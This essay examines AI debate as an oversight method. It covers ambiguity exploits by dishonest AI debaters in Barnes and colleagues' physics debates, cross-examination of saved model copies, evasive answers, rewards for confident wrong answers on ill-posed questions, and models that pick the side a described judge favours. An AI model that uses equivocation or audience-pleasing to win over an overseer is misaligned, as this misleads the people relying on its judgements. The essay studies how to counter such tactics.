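### Arguing about which concept to use

In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) describes the usual view that the right response to a merely verbal philosophical dispute is to declare it over. Other philosophers think this is premature, because people who mean different things by a word can seriously disagree about how to use it.

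Two people who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture may agree about what interrogators do to the prisoner and how much he suffers, but draw the boundaries of "torture" in different places. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Neither speaker says anything about the word itself, but by applying it to waterboarding or refusing to, each recommends a way of using it. The outcome matters a great deal because laws forbid torture and most people condemn it.

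Plunkett and Sundell mainly argue against a common inference in moral philosophy, that two people who really disagree about what is good must mean the same thing by "good". They reply that this doesn't follow, because the two people could mean different things and disagree about which meaning to adopt. So a debate judge who discovers that the two sides are using a word differently hasn't yet shown that they have nothing to argue about.

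In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), the same two philosophers separate these negotiations from disputes about how people already use a word. The question "Is waterboarding torture?" can thus start an argument about any of three things:

- what happens to the prisoner
- what "torture" currently means, in ordinary English or in a particular law
- what we should use "torture" to mean

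A judge's "yes" doesn't show which of these the debate was about. An answer key based on a dictionary would cover only current usage.

What a word should mean is a question in what Plunkett and others call conceptual ethics, the study of which concepts we should use and why. Conceptual engineering adds the practical work of designing better concepts and getting people to adopt them. The best choice may depend on the purpose. A scientist may want categories that match real divisions in nature, while a legislator may want ones that treat people fairly. Plunkett and Sundell allow that when people negotiate over a word just to pass the time, no proposal may be better than any other.

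Chalmers accepts much of this. He describes astronomers' argument about Pluto as plainly verbal and also as a debate about what "planet" ought to mean, given the word's roles in science and culture. He considers that question substantive but wants people to ask it openly. Someone who argues about what Pluto *is* will cite facts about Pluto that both sides already accept, when the useful evidence would concern what astronomers need the word for.

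In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems plausible, since two people can mean exactly the same thing by "cruel" and still disagree about whether cruelty is ever justified, while two others can argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich when no value is at stake.

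The approach does give the teletransporter question a practical use. If the machines became common, legislators would have to decide whether the person on Mars was still married, owned the traveller's house and could go to prison for the traveller's crimes. They might sensibly decide that the traveller survives under marriage law but not for life insurance. A debate about whether to adopt such a rule could be useful, but the judge would need to know that this was the subject.

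### One claim with two readings

James, Chalmers and the others assume that people confused about a word want to clear up the confusion, but a debater rewarded for winning may not. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their physics debates after tightening the rules to stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject. Each debater had to support its position with two to four short claims totaling no more than 250 characters. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single claim and the objection to it. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round. These rules kept the debaters on topic but separated each claim from the argument it was meant to support.

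The dishonest debater could take advantage of this with an ambiguous claim, *X*. On one reading, *X*₁, the claim is true but doesn't imply the debater's conclusion, *Y*. On another reading, *X*₂, it implies *Y* but is false. The debater argues:

1. *X* is true.
2. If *X* is true, then *Y* is true.
3. Therefore *Y* is true.

A debater can answer an attack on step 1 by reading the ambiguous term *X* as *X*₁, and an attack on step 2 by reading it as *X*₂, even though no single reading makes both steps true.

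The team's main example involves an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This argument is wrong, although it sounds reasonable, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so the iceberg takes up 90 litres below the waterline. At first, 70 of those litres are ice and 20 are air. Then the air escapes, water fills the hole, and the ice sinks until it takes up 90 litres by itself. The ice now displaces 20 litres more than before, but the ice and air together displaced 90 litres at the start, so the water level hasn't changed and nothing spills.

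| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water level rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes, from 70 to 90 litres | Not necessarily, because the ice may only be replacing air |
| The ice and any air inside it | No, it stays at 90 litres | Yes |

An honest opponent could point out that the debater had relied on an increase for the whole iceberg and was now defending an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this worked sometimes but not reliably. The switch takes many words to explain, and the judge has to compare the debater's current claim with what it said in an earlier round.

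The judge can't rule against every debater that makes an ambiguous claim, because honest debaters make them too. If there were only two readings, the opponent could ask which one the debater meant, but the team found more ambiguities in the same phrase. "Displacement" could refer to the space the ice takes up or to the displacement that its weight causes, "weight" could mean two slightly different things, and the iceberg also displaces air. Resolving all of these ambiguities could take more text than the judge can read. The team expected the problem to get worse with less familiar concepts, and most people find personal identity harder to grasp than displacement.

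### Questioning a saved copy

To deal with this, Barnes and colleagues added a form of cross-examination. It works because the experimenters can save a copy of an AI model at any point in a debate and run the copy later. In the iceberg debate, it goes like this:

1. The dishonest debater gives its argument, and the experimenters save a copy of it at that moment.
2. The honest debater writes a question for the copy, of up to 200 characters. It asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice.
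3. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters, without knowing anything that has happened since.
4. The honest debater reads the answer and decides which part of the argument to attack. If the copy meant only the ice, the weak point is the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If it meant the ice and the air, the weak point is the claim that the displacement increases.
5. If the dishonest debater later switches to the other reading, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

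The dishonest debater's trick depends on choosing a meaning after seeing the attack. The copy has to choose beforehand, and either choice leaves a false step for the opponent to attack. Guessing doesn't help, because the honest debater can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten. If some answer "only the ice" and others "the ice and the air", the honest debater can quote both answers to show the judge the contradiction. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

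The same method protects the kind of counting argument on which Irving and colleagues built their case for debate. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The second range contains two primes only if it includes 5, which the debater has already counted. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater under cross-examination says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. That range contains only 7, so the opponent knows to attack the claim that there are two.

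A theoretical argument also supports cross-examination. In a debate about a long computation, the intermediate stages may be too large for the judge to read. A debater that lies about the result can describe the halfway stage vaguely, then interpret the description one way to defend the first half and another way to defend the second. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a saved copy of that debater for a single digit of the halfway stage and use the answer to find the half with the error. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read.

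Barnes and colleagues drew hope from this theory and several practical examples, but they also listed doubts. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team's substitutes were to replay the debate whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer, or to have a teammate who had left the room answer in the debater's place, which they had not yet tried. AI models are easy to copy, but training might be unstable. A dishonest model would do best if its copies gave consistent answers that its opponent, another copy of the same model, couldn't predict. The team suspected that a game with these incentives has no stable solution. A debater might also avoid saying anything definite, for example by complaining that the question is unclear.

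### Deciding what the question means

Cross-examination doesn't help when the question itself is ambiguous, as some of the team's physics problems were. The team saw disputes about wording mostly as a side effect of the experiment and didn't want debaters to spend the debate on them. So in later debates it appointed a question-definer, a person whose answers about the question's meaning both debaters had to accept.

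The question-definer sees the debaters' questions about the wording but not the debate. They may read other problems from the same collection to learn what simplifications its author usually makes, but they don't see the answer to the problem under debate, and they should know about as much physics as the judge. These restrictions make it hard for the question-definer to choose an interpretation that favours one side, because they don't know what the debaters are arguing or which answer is correct. The judge also no longer has to guess what the question's writer meant, which judges had to do in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

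### Both remedies on a philosophical question

Suppose a debater has to defend the claim that the traveller survives teletransportation. It argues that the same person steps out on Mars, so the traveller hasn't died. Like "the iceberg", "the same person" has two readings. It can mean someone exactly like the traveller, in the way that two new coins of the same kind are the same. The story guarantees that this is true, but it doesn't follow that the traveller is alive. It can also mean the very person who entered the machine. Then it follows that the traveller is alive, but the debater has assumed what it was supposed to prove.

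Cross-examination works well here. The opponent asks a saved copy whether "the same person" means the traveller or someone exactly like the traveller. If the copy says "someone exactly like the traveller", the opponent can point out that the machine might have made two such people, and they can't both be the one who walked in. If the copy says "the traveller", the opponent can ask for a reason to believe this besides the resemblance. In both cases the judge sees which part of the argument needs defending.

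But a debater can also give a consistent answer. It may say that by "survive" it means keeping one's memories, intentions and character, and stick to this for the whole debate. Its opponent may say just as consistently that it means remaining the same living animal. Neither is hiding anything, and each is right in its own sense, as the campers were. A third debater might say that surviving means still being there to have experiences, and that it can't explain this in simpler terms. It has also committed itself to a meaning, though perhaps a bedrock one, and the judge has no obvious way to check whether the traveller has survived in that sense.

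The question-definer can settle some of the details. They can rule that the machine makes a perfect copy, that it never makes two, and that it destroys the body on Earth before anyone appears on Mars. These rulings resemble the ruling that the water in the tub is fresh. When a debater asks what "survive" means, the question-definer has three main options:

- They can say that it means keeping one's memories and character. The answer is then yes, because the story says that the person on Mars has them.
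- They can say that it means remaining the same living animal. The answer is then no, because the machine destroys the animal.
- They can say that it has its ordinary meaning. The debaters must then argue about what that is, and Parfit and Olson disagree about whether our ordinary concept covers the case at all.

In the physics problems, the debaters still had to work out what the water would do once they knew what the question meant. Here, either definition decides the debate before it begins. Swinburne would object that neither definition mentions the soul, and that the question-definer had replaced the question with an easier one. Defining "survive" as having the same soul would restore his question, but it would also assume that people have souls. No restriction on what the question-definer reads can keep them neutral when the two sides disagree about what the word means.

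A question-definer could try to find out why someone is asking. If a life insurance company wants to know whether to pay, the question-definer can tell the debaters to go by the wording of the policy, which gives them something definite to argue about. But a traveller deciding whether to step into the teleporter wants to know whether they will wake up on Mars, and they can't learn that from a ruling on the word "survive".

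## Questions with several defensible answers

Philosophers who know one another's arguments about the teletransporter still disagree. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. According to *Survey Results*, 40% of those who answered thought the traveller dies and 35% thought the traveller survives. This split doesn't by itself show that both answers are defensible, because a disagreement like this can have four different causes, and both sides can be right in only some of those cases.

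### One truth that people dispute

Historians have argued for centuries about whether Richard III ordered the killing of his two nephews, who disappeared from the Tower of London in 1483. The evidence is thin enough that careful historians disagree, but Richard either gave the order or he didn't, so some of them must be wrong. Someone who knew all the facts could answer yes or no. Without those facts, the best anyone can do is estimate how likely it is that he did it.

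"Defensible" may mean only that a belief is reasonable on the available evidence. In the 2020 survey, 70% of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% thought they can't. Someone in the majority can still believe that one of the two people is mistaken. A question is pluralistic only if at least two of its competing answers remain defensible after full reflection, when nobody has anything left to find out or think through.

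### No fact to settle the question

Suppose a man's hair is thinning, and someone asks whether he is bald. A person who knows that he has 40,000 hairs and where each one grows may still be unable to answer yes or no. If neither his hair nor the way we use the word "bald" settles the matter, the question is indeterminate. A fully informed person should describe his hair and say that he is a borderline case.

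One theory of such cases, supervaluationism, considers every acceptable way of making the word precise, such as defining "bald" as having fewer than 30,000 hairs, or fewer than 50,000. A statement is true if it is true on all of these definitions, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "He is bald" is therefore neither true nor false, but "Either he is bald or he isn't" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. Pairing an answer with its denial avoids some false dichotomies, but it doesn't help here, because neither answer is true even though the two seem to cover every possibility.

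Other philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although we can't know what it is. In the survey, which let respondents choose more than one view, 24% favoured this kind of view, 52% located vagueness in language, and 21% located it in the world itself. So even the standard example of a question with no answer may have one that we can't know.

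Mathematics has a similar dispute about the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Of the 478 philosophers who answered a question about whether the hypothesis nevertheless has a definite truth value, 38% thought it does and 29% thought it doesn't. The proofs leave both views open, because the axioms may not capture every fact about sets.

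### Answers that are right by different standards

Ana says that liquorice is tasty and Ben says that it isn't. Both have tried it and neither has anything more to learn about it. In "Faultless Disagreement" (2004), Max Kölbel describes cases in which one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. Some ordinary assumptions seem to rule this out:

1. Ana believes that liquorice is tasty, and Ben believes that it isn't.
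2. Either liquorice is tasty or it isn't.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.
4. If liquorice is tasty, Ben has made a mistake. If it isn't, Ana has.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel changes step 3. He says it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. Ana's belief is true by her taste and Ben's is true by his, so step 4 no longer follows.

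Kölbel's account lets Ana and Ben use "tasty" in the same sense and still disagree, so their dispute isn't verbal. A simpler explanation is that "tasty" means "tasty to me", but then they disagree no more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not." Ben can naturally reply "No, it isn't" to Ana, which would be odd if she were only reporting that she enjoys liquorice.

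John MacFarlane develops a different version in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). He argues that the truth of "liquorice is tasty" depends on the taste of whoever assesses the claim, even if someone else made it. An adult who called liquorice tasty as a child but no longer likes it should therefore take the claim back. This makes "faultless" weaker than it sounds. Ben can accept that Ana judged sensibly by her own taste, but her claim is false by his, so he can't consistently call both of them right.

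A fully informed person could say that liquorice is tasty by Ana's standard and not by Ben's. In an assigned debate, though, a judge who likes liquorice would vote for Ana, one who dislikes it would vote for Ben, and each would be right by their own standard.

It is much harder to believe that morality works this way. If it did, someone who defended slavery could be right by his own standard, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory. In the survey, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts independent of our opinions, and 26% favoured anti-realism.

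### Values that can't be ranked

In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many genuine values, that these can conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. A society may have to give up some liberty for equality, or the reverse. On his view, both are really valuable and not just matters of taste, so two people can agree about everything that matters and still reasonably choose differently.

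Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. Suppose that, for a particular person, neither career is better. It may seem that the two must be equally good, but the small-improvement argument suggests otherwise:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Adding £500 a year to the lawyer's salary would settle the matter in favour of law.
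3. The extra £500 doesn't settle it.
4. So the two careers aren't equal either.

Joseph Raz concluded that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some hopeless painter. We can imagine a slightly better painter, then another, until we reach Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no one of these small improvements can make a painter impossible to compare with Mozart if the previous painter was comparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

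This argument looks a lot like the claim that, because losing one hair never makes a man bald, nobody ever goes bald. John Broome explains the careers case differently. He thinks "better than" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which career is better. Alternatively, one career may be slightly better and the person can't tell, in which case step 1 is false.

If Chang is right, a fully informed adviser should say that neither career is better, that they aren't equally good, and that either would be a reasonable choice. A judge who had to choose could reasonably pick law, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the verdict that law was better.

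### The argument from disagreement

We can say what makes each side right about the liquorice, and perhaps about the careers. With the teletransporter, people who think that both answers are right often start from the disagreement itself. Their argument goes something like this:

1. Competent philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether the traveller survives.
2. They know the same facts about the case and the same arguments.
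3. If one answer were right, they would have converged on it by now.
4. They haven't, so no single answer is right.
5. So more than one answer is right.

Even if step 4 is true, step 5 doesn't follow, because perhaps none of the answers is right. In *Ethics* (1977), for example, J. L. Mackie argued that the best explanation of moral disagreement is that there are no objective moral values. He concluded that ordinary moral claims are false, because they assume that such values exist.

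Step 3 is weaker still. A monist, who thinks the question has one right answer, can cite long disagreements among experts in which one side was right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Someone who applied the argument in 1950 would have concluded that there was no single right answer about whether Africa and South America had once been joined.

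A pluralist can reply that geologists were missing evidence, while the teletransporter story already includes everything relevant. Swinburne would deny that the story is complete, since it doesn't mention the soul. But people can disagree even when they have all the facts. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant discussed a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different one with a goat behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Vos Savant said, correctly, that switching wins two times out of three. Nearly 1,000 people with doctorates wrote to tell her she was wrong, even though they had all the information they needed to work out the answer.

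The monist can also explain why philosophy in particular has so many unsettled questions. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell observed that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, the subject "ceases to be called philosophy". Physics and psychology both began as parts of philosophy. If questions leave philosophy once people learn to answer them, philosophers will always be left with the ones they can't yet answer, even if every question has a single right answer.

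Some of the disagreement has causes that have little to do with the truth. Bourget and Chalmers asked whether one ought to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five and, separately, whether one ought to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Among philosophers who chose one of the offered answers, the share who would divert the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which question came first. 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion who chose a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may know better arguments, but many of them probably chose the field because they were already religious.

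The argument also undermines itself. Philosophers disagree about whether questions like this have more than one right answer. If lasting disagreement showed that no single answer was right, then it wouldn't simply be true that the teletransporter question has several right answers. A pluralist who thinks monists are mistaken has to give up step 3.

Some philosophers still argue for a single answer. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that there is no relevant difference between teletransportation and ordinary survival, so anyone who survives ordinary life also survives the machine. It adds that this may leave us with little reason, for our own sake, to care about surviving at all. If the argument works, the 40% who chose "death" are wrong. Someone who had already decided that both answers were defensible would have less reason to look for a flaw in the argument, or to change their mind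 if they found none.

The monist's reply seems to me too strong for disagreement alone to establish pluralism.

We would expect lasting disagreement whether a question had several right answers or was very hard. Anyone who claims that a question has several right answers therefore needs a further reason specific to that question, such as an account of the standard by which each answer is right.

### How often philosophers decline the offered answers

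One can look at how many philosophers refuse to take either side of a question, instead of how many are on each side. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take their survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In six mainly English-speaking countries, they invited the regular staff of philosophy departments that had at least four members and offered an undergraduate degree. Elsewhere, they invited only philosophers who had published in English. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 additional ones.

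Respondents could accept one of the offered answers or lean towards it. They also had several other options:

- accept, reject or lean towards or against each answer separately, and so endorse a combination of views
- write in an alternative view
- say that the question is too unclear to answer
- say that there is no fact of the matter
- say that they are agnostic or undecided
- skip the question or say that they aren't familiar enough with it

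The percentages below, calculated from the published results, leave out people who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Chose one offered answer | Chose more than one | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is capital punishment permissible? | 93% | under 1% | 7% |
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces their brain? | 81% | under 1% | 18% |
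| Does the traveller survive teletransportation? | 74% | 1% | 25% |
| Which is right: deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics? | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| How confident should Sleeping Beauty be that the coin landed heads? | 46% | under 1% | 53% |

In the last of these problems, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one-half or one-third when she wakes.

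People can choose none of the offered answers without rejecting the question. The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down some of these responses. For Sleeping Beauty, 40% of respondents were agnostic or undecided, 8% called the question too unclear, and 3% said there was no fact of the matter. For the digital emulation, 5% called the question too unclear and 4% said there was no fact of the matter, together about half of those who chose neither survival nor death. The 25% for the teletransporter also combines people who rejected the question with people who were undecided or had another view.

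The 16% who combined theories of ethics aren't all pluralists either. Someone may accept both deontology, which bases ethics on duties, and virtue ethics, which bases it on good character, because they think the one true theory includes both. They would be giving a third answer while still believing that only one answer is right. But 31 people wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative view, so the table counts them among those who chose none of the theories.

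The number of people who combine answers may also depend on how easy the survey form makes it. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions*, which describes the 2009 survey, lists "Accept both" and "Reject both" among the options. The 2020 form let people rate each answer separately. In comparable departments, the share of respondents who didn't choose exactly one of the offered theories of truth rose from 17.5% in 2009 to 26.4% in 2020, counting those who skipped the question. The new form may explain part of the increase, though some philosophers may also have changed their minds.

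### What the survey can't count

The survey shows that fixed options leave out the views of many experts. If an experimenter assigned "survival" to one debater and "death" to the other, neither would be defending the views of a quarter of these philosophers. The survey doesn't show that those philosophers were right to want another option.

Choosing an offered answer doesn't show that the question was clear, either. The full wording in both surveys was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" Discover's *Who Are You?* noted in 2009 that the survey gave philosophers no further detail, and itself answered "Who cares?" Two people who both chose "survival" may have had different machines in mind or meant different things by "survival".

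The same problem affects more abstract questions. In *2020 philpapers survey results*, an online discussion of the survey, one commenter compares asking whether morality is subjective or objective to asking the same about the rules of baseball. People invented the rules, but a player can't change them at will, so there is a case for either answer. The commenter also thinks people mean such different things by "moral realism" that the term is mostly useless. Another participant disagrees, saying that many of the realists hold indefensible positions whatever they mean by the term. If the first commenter is right, many of the 62% who favoured moral realism may have meant different things by it.

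Some objections to a question are recorded under answers other than "too unclear". PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses* includes one philosopher's public answer about the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The survey offered "understands" and "doesn't understand", but this philosopher chose "alternative view" and wrote that the case isn't possible. A count of people who called the question too unclear wouldn't include this objection.

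The survey's respondents weren't a representative sample of philosophers. About 80% identified with the analytic tradition, which dominates in English-speaking countries, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half. The questions weren't a random sample of philosophical questions either, because Bourget and Chalmers looked for ones that suited a multiple-choice format and that at least half of the philosophers they invited would know. This probably excluded many questions with no natural list of answers, so even an exact count of the bad questions in the survey wouldn't tell us how common such questions are in philosophy as a whole.

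## What a forced choice does to debaters and judges

A survey can let philosophers reject both "survival" and "death", but the judge of an assigned debate has to name a winner. During training, the winner receives a reward whether or not its answer was right.

### The argument against assigned sides

The objection to using assigned debates on ill-posed questions has six steps.

1. The judge can return only two verdicts, one for each assigned answer.
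2. The verdict works as a training reward because it tends to follow the truth: a debater wins more often when its answer is right.
3. If the question is ill-posed, neither answer is right, so the verdict has no truth to follow.
4. The judge has to choose anyway, so something else decides the debate, such as which debater is more persuasive.
5. Training rewards the debater that the judge chose.
6. So on ill-posed questions, training rewards a model for confidently defending an answer that isn't right.

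The idea of a judge who can answer only true or false comes from the theory of debate. To work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm that reads a statement and "produces one bit: whether the statement is true or false." *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* still represents human judgment as a black-box oracle that answers every question with 0 or 1. The mathematics needs some such simplification, but it leaves the judge no way to answer that a question assumes something false. A human judge could easily notice a false assumption, though the rules of an assigned debate usually don't let them act on it.

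Both answers to an ill-posed question may be wrong, depending on how the experimenter words them. If one debater defends "the largest prime is odd" and the other simply denies it, the denial is true because there is no largest prime. But the debater defending the denial could still win by falsely arguing that the largest prime is even. On a pluralistic question, both answers are defensible, so the winner deserves its reward and only the loser's penalty is a mistake.

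Step 4 leaves out one good way for a judge to choose. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. A judge who did this could reward a debater for making fewer false statements than its opponent, which is worth doing on any question. This wouldn't help much with the question about the largest prime, because both debaters' cases rest on the same falsehood and neither gains by exposing it.

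Step 6 also needs qualifying. In an assigned debate the model didn't choose its answer, so the reward mainly strengthens the arguments and tactics that won. The answer itself affects training only if developers use the verdict as a label, for example by training another model to give whichever answer the judge preferred. So assigned debates on ill-posed questions could teach debaters to take any question at face value and sound sure about it, and a model trained on the verdicts could learn the judge's guesses as facts.

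### A hundred debates

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer runs assigned debates on 100 questions, 30 of them ill-posed. On the other 70, the debater with the true answer wins 85% of the time.

| Questions | Debates that reward a right answer | Debates that reward a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 well-posed | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 ill-posed | 0 | 30 |
| All 100 | 59.5 | 40.5 |

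An experimenter who could score only the questions with an answer key would report that debate works 85% of the time. That figure would be accurate for those questions, but across all questions, two in five rewards went to wrong answers.

Nearly three quarters of the wrong rewards come from ill-posed questions, and a better judge can't prevent those. A perfect judge would raise the share of rewards that go to right answers from 59.5% to 70%. Removing half of the ill-posed questions beforehand would also raise it to 70%, because 59.5 of the remaining 85 debates would reward a right answer. Nobody knows the real share of ill-posed questions. If it were 10% instead of 30%, only 23.5 of the 100 debates would reward a wrong answer.

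Suppose one of the questions is whether a traveller survives the teletransporter. One debater says that the traveller steps out on Mars with every memory and plan intact. The other says that the machine destroys a living person, who never wakes up. The judge finds the second description more vivid and votes for "dies". If Parfit is right that the question is empty, the developer has rewarded one debater and penalised the other, though their answers describe the same events equally well.

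The most helpful remark in this debate would have been that both sides agree about everything that happens on Earth and Mars. Neither debater had any reason to make it, because a debater in a zero-sum game gains only by damaging its opponent's case more than its own, and this remark damages both cases equally.

If Olson or Swinburne is right, the question has a true answer and belongs with the other 70. The debate record would contain two confident speeches and a verdict whether or not the question has a true answer, so a developer can't fill in the table for real questions by looking at who won.

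### Assuming that one debater is honest

The judge's instructions can make the problem worse. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater "is perfectly honest and never lies or misleads". Two rules follow from this:

- If the judge finds convincing evidence that a debater has lied, that debater should lose.
- If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can take it to be true.

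These rules make judging easier, because catching a lie is simpler than weighing two whole cases against each other. But both rules fail when the question is whether the largest prime is odd or even. Neither debater can defend its answer without assuming that a largest prime exists, so the debaters both accept this and the judge takes it to be true. Suppose the debater arguing for "even" claims that 9 is prime, and its opponent catches the mistake. The judge concludes that the debater who made the claim isn't honest, so the opponent must be, and the largest prime is odd. This reasoning is valid, but it starts from a false assumption.

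Under another instruction, if the debaters stop disputing each other's objections before the last permitted round, the judge should assume that the remaining claims have no obvious flaws, since an opponent would have pointed them out. This is sensible when a flaw in one case helps the other side. But Euclid's proof undermines both cases, so neither debater has a reason to mention it.

Barnes and colleagues knew that their assumption could be false. They argued that this wouldn't matter as long as honest debaters beat dishonest ones, because a model that plays to win would then become honest, and how judges treated a debate between two liars would make no difference. This defence requires that debaters be able to play honestly, and a debater assigned "odd" can't, because it must either defend a falsehood or abandon its side. The assumption was much safer for the team's own physics problems,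 which had one right answer, though even there they had not fully worked out how it might affect model training.

They also expected dishonest debaters to dodge cross-examination questions by replying that neither offered option was correct. The opponent could then quote this reply to the judge as a sign of evasion. A debater that gave the same reply honestly would look just as evasive.

### How often models stay neutral

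A rule allowing ties might solve much of the problem if judges tended to notice when a question had no single right answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice this. Its No-Consensus Benchmark contains about 900 questions, drawn from ten datasets and each paired with two opposing answers. The questions cover topics such as taste ("Is it more enjoyable to listen to live music than recorded music?"), manners, moral dilemmas, politics and unsolved problems ("Are there parallel universes?"). Where the researchers knew how people had answered, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people had agreed.

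They tested five models in three roles:

- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable.
- As a judge, it read a short written case for each answer. In one version it compared the two and could declare a tie. In another it scored each case separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- As a debater, it argued against a copy of itself for three rounds. A third copy judged the debate and could declare a tie.

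The table gives the percentage of neutral results in each role. These are averages of the published figures, with each dataset counting equally.

| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two cases | Scoring each case separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | under 1% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | under 1% | 29% | 62% |
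| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

All five models were less neutral after a debate than when they answered directly, though the difference was small for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet all five declared more ties after a debate than when they compared two short cases without one. The loss of neutrality may therefore come less from debate than from being asked to compare. The prompts also differed, so this can't be determined from the figures.

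Declaring a tie is also different from calling a question debatable. A judge may think both answers are reasonable and still vote for the debater who argued better. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and presentation, and often gave equal marks when both cases were well made. Some of the fall in neutrality probably comes from judging the arguments instead of the question, so that part doesn't show that the models stopped treating the question as open.

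Every test in the table offered a neutral option. In a preliminary test without one, GPT-4o could answer freely, but it often picked one of the two positions and didn't turn neutral on its own. The researchers therefore offered neutrality explicitly in every role, to give the models the best chance of using it. A debate that assigns positions and forbids ties removes that option.

The benchmark can't measure how often neutrality was correct, because people also disagree about questions that have one right answer. It includes the question "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", for example, and the researchers acknowledge that people may dispute its inclusion. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

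### What wins debates about subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked more closely at what decides a debate when there is no answer key. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also other contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. This filter made the beliefs easier to study, but it probably also removed many of the questions on which the models' views were least settled.

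Before some debates, the experimenters described the judge to one of the models and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote these descriptions to conflict with what the model believed. A model that preferred doing one's duty to taking revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive. The other model then had to take the opposite side. In other debates, each model defended both sides in turn.

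When the models had a description of the judge, they often dropped their own belief and chose the side it favoured. Without one, they rarely changed sides. The description was only a test of the debaters, since the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. A side chosen this way is little evidence about the question, because it reflects what the model has learned about its audience.

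Three things affected who won.

- **The debater.** OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates in the format where both sides wrote at the same time.
- **The debater's belief.** All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.
- **The speaking order.** When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. It could answer everything its opponent had said, and nobody could answer its last speech.

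Carro and colleagues take the second result as support for the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' beliefs, so a debater defending its own belief was often arguing for what the judge already thought. Carro and colleagues themselves suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions, because it tended to favour the same answer whoever was arguing.

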